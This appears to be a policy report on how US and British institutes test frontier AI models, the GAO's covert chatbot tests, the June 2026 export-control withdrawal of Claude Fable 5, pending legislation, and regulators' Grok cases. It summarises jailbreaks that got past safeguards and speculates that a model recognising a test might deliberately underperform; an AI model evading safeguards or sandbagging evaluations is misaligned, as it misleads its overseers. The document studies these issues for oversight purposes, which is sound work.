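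If the same delay held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, open-weight models would reach its level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The institute warns against assuming this, because its comparison covers only open-weight models that match closed ones from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever measured, and nobody knows whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps as quickly. But the real gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one, because the testers made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

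CAISI found a longer delay for DeepSeek's model, which it evaluated in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and more often on easier ones.

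On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests were also not public, so their answers were less likely to be in the model's training data.

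The average lag of eight months combines a large gap in hacking with a small one in science, a difference that matters for misuse. On 285 difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 percent, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. NIST found in 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model also trailed American ones most in cyber and software engineering. But on FrontierScience, a test of physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 72 and five points behind GPT-5.5. The eight-month average is therefore a poor estimate of the lag in scientific knowledge, which may be close to zero. These scores don't measure skill with weapons, though, and models of unequal ability can score alike when the questions are easy.

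CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. UK AISI had also matched the model to Opus 4.6 on its short cyber tasks. Agreement between two government laboratories is more convincing than either result alone, and it makes it less likely that Washington was exaggerating or playing down a Chinese rival's ability.

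CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. When used as an agent, it also seemed harder to hijack through instructions hidden in the material it reads. But NIST (2026) warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. Similarly, safeguards hardly interfered with UK AISI's tests of open-weight models.

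### Chemistry and biology

DualChem is the first test from a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses. Experts compiled its 600 chemistry questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover procedures that could lead to either a useful material or a dangerous one. Such questions are probably closer to what a careful attacker would ask than the openly harmful requests that earlier tests concentrated on.

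Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

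Not all of those answers should count as failures, because most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question have an innocent reason. A model that refused all such questions would be of little use to chemists. The lack of a relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that the models did not take risk into account when responding.

The accuracy figures also help in judging the danger. If a model has a 67 percent chance of giving correct advice on each step of a ten-step procedure, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole procedure right only about 2 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and a trained chemist would spot many of them, but a beginner couldn't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. DualChem doesn't test how people use the answers, so it can't show how much a beginner would gain from them.

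In biology, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet. This result shows that models can give people real help with planning. Somebody with a good plan still has to obtain the materials, keep cells alive, avoid contamination and recognise when an experiment has gone wrong. Laboratory workers learn such skills largely by practice, and a written plan is a poor substitute for that practice.

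The same document gives the clearest public measure of progress on safeguards. The institute's specialists needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work would probably deter a casual user, but not a determined group. These findings are a year old, and both the models and their safeguards have changed a good deal since.

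### The auditors who tested in secret

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a simpler test. It used four popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to plan attacks, without telling the companies that make them. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced plans the auditors judged viable, each in under 12 hours.

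Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had requested the study. The testers ran the experiment once per chatbot, randomly assigning each one a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They did not carry out any part of the plans. To judge whether the plans were viable, they did research, surveilled locations and consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. The published version omits the prompts, the technical instructions and which chatbot produced which plan.

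All four platforms at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around these safeguards with well-known techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and counted about a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something safer. According to the same article, Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, replied that his team had still got what it wanted.

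Walsh's argument is stronger, because an attacker needs only one workable plan, and a high refusal rate is little reassurance if persistence produces that plan. The companies' other replies are more persuasive. All four said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail, and it objected to comparing the chatbots. That objection was right, because a single run of each chatbot cannot show which is safer.

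The study is weak evidence of uplift. The GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and argues that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. But the study had no second group of testers using a search engine, so nobody measured how much time the chatbots saved. The study is much better evidence about safeguards, because it shows that people with ordinary accounts could get past those of all four leading companies.

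The institutes may have missed this, or they may have found it and did not publish it. Their published cyber tests mostly measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, while the GAO tested finished products as a customer would use them. Bombs and physical attacks on substations are also not among the three threats listed in CAISI's mandate. And CAISI had paused its public reports on model reviews by the time the GAO published, so it might have shared any similar finding only with the companies and other officials.

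The GAO's main advantage was its independence from developers. It answers to Congress, and it had no early access to lose because it hadn't asked for any. Because it tested in secret, the companies couldn't prepare for the test or treat the testers' accounts differently. However, it could examine only products already on sale, not unreleased models or models without safeguards.

### When a model recognises a test

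All of these results are reliable only if a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, so testers would underestimate its abilities.

This problem affects some findings more than others. Deliberate failure can only lower a score, so the 12 times GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy are still evidence of ability. A jailbreak that works in a test also proves that the safeguards have a weakness, even if the model recognised the test. Low scores and frequent refusals are harder to trust. Covert testing with ordinary accounts, as the GAO did, gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, though a strange series of requests might still be a clue.

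Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. If a model can find a published solution online, a high score may reflect only its ability to search. UK AISI did the Zero Energy runs without internet access. The builders also hadn't planted a route, so they had no official solution that could leak.

### What the tests have changed

The best-documented repair came from joint work by the American and British institutes with Anthropic. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that could evade standard detection tools. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic considered it so serious that it rebuilt the whole structure of its safeguards instead of patching them. A Reuters article carried by teiss reports that CAISI also found several smaller weaknesses in Anthropic's safety measures, which the company said it had fixed.

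Anthropic had given CAISI both released and unreleased models, along with detailed notes on its safety mechanisms and known weaknesses. The company concluded that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated flaws. That conclusion supports the case for cooperation, which the GAO's study seems to undermine. Testers who knew how Anthropic had built its defences could show the company why its design needed replacing, whereas the GAO's auditors could show only that a weakness existed.

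OpenAI's tighter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to credit to the tests. UK AISI finished testing on 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety documentation four days later. The company already rated the model Critical, so it would probably have restricted the model anyway.

Tests have also prompted action beyond the developers. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their defences. The NCSC, a branch of GCHQ, used a measurement supplied by UK AISI, which is the division of labour expected under the rival reading. UK AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several real ones.

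None of these repairs is known to have stopped an attacker. Anthropic fixed a vulnerability that someone could have used, but neither the company nor the institutes have identified anyone who tried to use it afterwards and failed. Such a person might have given up or switched to another model, leaving nothing to count. ABC News mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model, but does not attribute their failure to any government test.

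A developer could gather better evidence by recording each weakness the institutes report, then searching its logs for later attempts to exploit it by people with a clearly harmful aim. It could share the number of attempts with the institutes without publishing the technique. Even one well-documented case would show that a government test had prevented an attacker from getting a dangerous answer.

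## Can anyone stop a dangerous model on the strength of these tests?

Anthropic voluntarily rebuilt its safeguards after government testers broke them. If it had refused, neither institute could have kept the model off the market. British ministers have no specific power to block a model either. The US commerce secretary comes close to having that power. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, but there is no public evidence that a test by either institute prompted him.

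### Four powers over a model

A government may have the power to see a model before release, advise its developer, delay the release, or withdraw a model that people already use, but having one of these powers doesn't mean it has the others.

| Power | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| See a model before release | UK AISI, if the developer agrees. No law requires access. | CAISI, under voluntary agreements. The NSA and other agencies, under the voluntary framework that followed Trump's June order. |
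| Advise the developer | UK AISI and the NCSC. Neither can require a change. | CAISI and other agencies, on the same terms. |
| Delay a release | Nobody has a specific legal power. Ministers can ask. | The White House can ask. Congress has passed no law for the purpose. |
| Withdraw a released model | Nobody has a specific legal power over the model itself, though regulators can act against some services that use it. | The Commerce Department, indirectly, through export controls. |

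The institutes have only the first two powers, and only by consent. Trump's June order doesn't change this, because it invokes no authority from Congress to bind companies.

### Why British testers need an invitation

The best closed models run on American companies' servers. UK AISI can buy access after release like any other customer, so it depends most on developers' goodwill in the weeks before release, when problems are easier to fix. Developers that grant early access get free work from very good testers and can tell customers about it. They may still refuse because of the delay, the risk of a leak and, since 2026, the risk of annoying the US government.

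The White House showed how much the last reason matters when it asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. When testing resumed in October, the Cabinet Office said this followed work with leading developers "and the US Government". Britain apparently needed Washington's agreement as well as the companies'.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety. If UK AISI thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and the developer thinks they are adequate, the developer's opinion prevails.

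The American framework could leave British testers with less time even if every developer wants to help. As RUSI notes, Trump's order lets the US government preview models before any other trusted partner. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March, American officials use their full 30 days, trusted partners get it on 31 March and the public gets it on 14 April. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has two weeks, which is enough for many automated tests but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems found. If foreign governments can't be trusted partners, UK AISI gets the model on the same day as the public.

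Other governments have the same worry. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, called it "very important" to include strategic partners in the process. He wanted countries to apply similar standards together instead of having Washington impose them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

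The administration had already tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back. An official told Axios that this attempt "was unsuccessful", according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Then officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

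Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) summarises the account by Reuters, which saw a copy. Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models and to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using them. The administration feared that the models could reach the intelligence services of countries like China and Russia. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

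The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The order applied even to Anthropic's non-American employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

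Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban on access extended to cyber defenders in partner countries. As written, the ban also covered UK AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier.

The government lifted the export controls in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in another letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

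By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often, a tradeoff the company accepted.

### Did an institute's test play a part?

As far as anyone outside the government knows, Amazon's report triggered the directive. The institutes' tests before the launch had been reassuring. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

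Amazon's finding doesn't contradict the testers' claim that nobody had broken the whole system. Anthropic says the method was narrow, so it could have exposed a weakness in one part of the system without breaking all of it.

It is harder to say whether the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift, since they could have used another model instead of Fable 5. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, not what the same technique might have extracted against harder targets.

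According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not CAISI's own words. If it is accurate, the result was as much a reason not to issue the original order as a reason to lift it. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so he could have asked for its opinion before he wrote to Anthropic, but nobody has shown that he did.

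CAISI's tests may have helped persuade him to relent, but the timing fits another explanation just as well. An official told Axios in June that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national-security systems. The models came back about two and a half weeks later.

The classified benchmark can't have played a part in the order either, because officials had until early August to build it. The order was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold, as Transformer complained.

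Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for rating jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison is right. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about specific criteria on that Friday evening, not just the word "jailbreak". But companies that sell models shouldn't be the only ones to set the score at which a government acts, and CAISI would be an obvious body to test the scale.

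### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Officials had requested the preview instead of an open launch, and OpenAI told the government which trusted partners were taking part. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch.

OpenAI agreed to a request from officials, who used no export control and publicly cited no statute. The company had shown the government the model's abilities before the launch. No published test result explains the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether the preview made anyone safer. It could have if the partners used the time to repair their systems.

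*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which may explain why the request was persuasive.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress builds its case from several steps, none of which it considers a licensing system alone. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs like this:

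1. Officials decide which models need special treatment, by standards the public can't see.
2. They have shown that they can take a model off the market, and that they will.
3. A major developer has since changed its launch at their request and waited for approval.
4. A sensible developer will therefore get approval before releasing a powerful model, even though no law requires it.

The first premise is true but weak without the others, because a secret label has no legal consequence for the model. The second premise is the strongest. It rests on a single order, but that order removed a product Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The third premise also rests on a single case, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products.

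The administration says the framework is voluntary, and Trump's order states that it creates no licensing requirement. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, defended the order by saying that the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and that companies could comply without delaying their releases. By the end of the month, his claim about delays no longer looked accurate.

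Anthropic's behaviour before 9 June gives the administration a better argument. Officials asked the company to wait, but it declined and released the models, which no licensing authority would have allowed. But three days later it lost both models, and the next company asked to wait will remember that loss at least as well as the release.

On balance, "licensing" fairly describes the pressure on a large American company with a powerful closed model, but not the protection the company gets. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a deadline, a right of appeal and a document the holder can rely on afterwards. Anthropic got a letter without specific details of the security concern. Transformer called the result the worst version of licensing, though it said some kind of licensing may well be necessary.

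Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who, before an election, approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It accepts that another administration might also have restricted Anthropic's models, and that a president may need a temporary power to do so. It objects to the use of such a power without disclosure or any role for the courts or Congress.

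The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute about military use of its models. Nobody has shown that the June order was retaliation, but a published reason and threshold would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

### How far export law stretches

The government hasn't published Lutnick's letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to chip companies about particular Chinese customers.

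The letter covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known use of export controls of this kind. The stated fear was cyberattack, which fits awkwardly under a power designed for weapons of mass destruction.

Another possible basis is the part of the Act about "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase RUSI connects with the directive. Officials are supposed to identify such technologies through a process that includes public comment, and they can't have had time for that three days after a launch.

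Anthropic might have argued all this in court, but it complied and negotiated instead. The Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so the company could have relied mainly on constitutional claims and the argument that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. A lawsuit could also easily have lasted longer than 18 days.

The main constitutional claim would be free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

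These cases help a developer that wants to publish a model more than one that sells access to it, because a court might see switching off a paid service as a restriction on commerce. Model weights also differ from source code, which programmers write and read. They are billions of numbers that no human wrote and nobody can read in the ordinary sense. The objection would be much stronger if officials made their approval depend on what a model says about politics. The Center for American Progress fears this will happen, because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI".

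Export control is also a clumsy safety tool. It removed Fable 5 from American users only because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality. A developer that had verified its customers' nationalities could have kept serving Americans and complied fully with the letter. That would have left the model available to an American extortionist while denying it to a hospital's security team in Leeds.

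### Models nobody can switch off

Anthropic could obey within hours because the models ran on computers it controlled. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would achieve very little after release. American export rules also don't normally cover published software.

In the June episode, for example, Anthropic said that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its models. The US government kept Fable 5 from everybody for 18 days while Kimi K2.7 remained available.

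Withdrawing a model would be more useful if the model were a bigger advance. It could give defenders roughly four to seven months, which is how long UK AISI estimates open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, provided somebody tells the defenders what to repair.

Officials know about the gap. In early August the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might extend its framework to open models. The extension would make most sense for American developers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just met Trump and Lutnick. The government could ask Nvidia to delay publication, which is the only one of the stronger powers that works on an open model. A Chinese developer would have little reason to comply with such a request. Washington might stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese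 model, as it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024, but people could still run their own copies.

The Commons business committee drew a similar conclusion for Britain. It lists the lack of power to halt deployment and the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" as separate gaps. It also notes that most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's legal reach.

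### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The relevant ones differ mainly in whether they would let anyone stop a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would not obviously give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model on the strength of these tests. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in the House on 23 July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer: published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. These would give officials much better information, and companies would have to provide some of it even if they didn't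 want to. But a duty to report a danger does not itself require a developer to wait until someone has dealt with it.

Senate negotiators went further in a draft that Reuters described in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws is a large concession to the industry. States would lose powers they have now in return for a federal power that officials might seldom use.

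Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Center for American Progress also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act, and regards both it and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts at the problem. None of these bills had become law by early December.

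A power to block models would not by itself do much for CAISI. Congress could give that power to the commerce secretary and leave him free to ignore the testers, which would strengthen the legal basis for Lutnick's June order but change little else. Or it could require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI, set a deadline for the tests, and require the secretary to respond in writing to any finding of serious danger. The secretary would still decide, but he could no longer act without a test or quietly ignore the results.

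Anthropic also says it wants a law, and in its June statement it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Until such a law exists, the company has promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them. It made that offer to "designated government partners", and CAISI was only one of several bodies it had been dealing with.

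### Britain's cyber bill

Labour ministers once planned an AI bill that, according to Tech Monitor, would have made the voluntary testing agreements binding, but it never came. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, reported that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, contained several digital bills but no AI bill.

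Ministers have instead tried to add some powers over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. By early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose modestly, as helping the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

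In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the plan, Smith (2026) describes what is probably the same amendment in much stronger terms. She reads it as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and sanction them if they refuse. The bill could reach a developer indirectly, by making it a "critical supplier" if an electricity company relies on its model.

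Both descriptions may be fair, since a broadly worded power can have a modest purpose. But even on Smith's reading, the powers belong to the government, and UK AISI would presumably do the testing for it. The bill was still not law at the end of November, when Andy Burnham promised to pass it. A month after the amendment, the Commons business committee still listed the powers to obtain and halt models among those Britain lacks.

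One proposal would have allowed a finding by the institute to change a company's legal duties. In an August list of amendments published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron proposed that a company lose what appears to be the bill's exemption for small digital companies if the Information Commission or the "Artificial Intelligence Security Institute" determined that its service posed a risk to public safety. This is a small power, and the proposal came from a single peer, not from ministers.

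Ministers don't seem to agree about how far to go. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed its own law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Days before Reynolds spoke to the BBC, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

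Reynolds's fear has some basis, though the best available figures suggest he overstates it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. If the EU's binding AI law, which Britain lacks, explains the whole difference, it affected about four releases in every hundred. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

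Those figures cover products already on sale, but UK AISI needs access to models before they go on sale. A company would lose customers by leaving the British market, but it would lose almost nothing by ending a voluntary test. The hardest case would be if Parliament required a developer to show UK AISI a model and Washington told it not to. The developer would almost certainly obey Washington and release the model late in Britain, or not at all. Parliament could avoid most of that conflict by starting the duty on the day a model goes on sale, but British testers would then lose the early warning that makes their work most useful.

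## Who handles everyday AI harms, and with what powers?

Unlike the institutes, the regulators that deal with everyday AI harms can order a company to hand over its records, fine it and, in some countries, ask a court to block its service. But they usually begin a case after the harm has started, and it can take years.

### From a complaint to an appeal

Suppose a British dating app adds a chatbot, and a fault lets some users read other people's conversations with it. Once the company discovers the leak, it has 72 hours to report it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Users can also complain to the ICO. The ICO can demand documents, order the company to change how it handles data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine,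 the ICO must notify the company and consider its reply. The company can then appeal to a tribunal.

If users instead made illegal images with the chatbot and shared them on the app, Ofcom would handle the case because it enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints, but it uses them to find services that fail to protect their users. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

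If the app had advertised its conversations as private, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could treat that as a misleading claim. Until April 2025 the CMA had to take such consumer cases to court. It can now decide them itself and fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The company can appeal to the High Court. The CMA has played no visible part in the three cases described below.

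The United States has no general data-protection regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first breach. Instead, it obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks the order. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and many can ask a court for penalties for a first breach.

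Every EU country has a data-protection authority with powers much like the ICO's. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European office normally leads the case. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland.

By October 2026 Ofcom had collected less than 2 percent of the value of its online-safety fines. It had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that most of the early cases involved small overseas services (Griffiths, 2026). He expects large technology companies to be more likely to pay, partly because they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize.

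A fine can still change what a company does. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and the provider introduced them. Ofcom fined it another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. No AI safety institute can penalise a developer for refusing to answer its questions.

### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it in its own app or on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were using Grok to undress real women and children in photos.

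The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million for roughly the same period. Even the lower figure averages more than 160,000 images a day.

**Canada.** Philippe Dufresne, the privacy commissioner, opened his case on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June. Canadian law requires companies to have consent to use personal information, and to use it only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains how he applied those rules to fake images.

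Dufresne first found that a fake picture is personal information because it appears to be about a specific person, even though what it depicts never happened. The companies then argued that their users were responsible, since users had written the prompts. Dufresne replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. This was the most important point in the case, because if the companies had been right, privacy law would have barely covered AI tools that act on a user's request.

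Dufresne concluded that both companies had broken the law and recommended that they suspend the image generator until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused. "And I can't force them to do it," he said, according to *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (Bryant, 2026). Canada's commissioner can't issue binding orders or fines, so he would have to take the companies to federal court, a process he called lengthy and expensive. The companies did agree to send him regular progress reports and independent audits until he considers the problem solved.

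X said its changes had cut Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content by about half. It didn't give the original number, so Dufresne couldn't tell how many such images Grok was still producing.

**Britain.** Ofcom has far stronger powers than Dufresne but has taken longer. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The investigation covers X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from encountering it and remove it quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using Ofcom's accounts and devices.

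In October Ofcom announced some of what it had learned. Grok was still producing sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the person had not consented (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) gives this finding from Reuters). Ofcom had also learned that some accounts could see pornography without an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without a finding to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which X can respond to before the final one.

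Ofcom is investigating only X. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of the Online Safety Act for chatbots, and it determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. According to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a guide by the law firm Katten, the Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography.

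The ICO's powers reach further than Ofcom's because data-protection law applies to anyone who handles personal data, so the ICO can investigate the company that made the model. The ICO announced that it would examine X and xAI, including how they had developed Grok and what safeguards they had built into it (ICO, 2026). Its penalties are lower than Ofcom's.

**The European Union.** The European Commission opened a case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 17 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X's handling of Europeans' personal data. The European Commission's case was still open in early December. Neither the Irish authority nor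 the ICO appears to have announced a decision.

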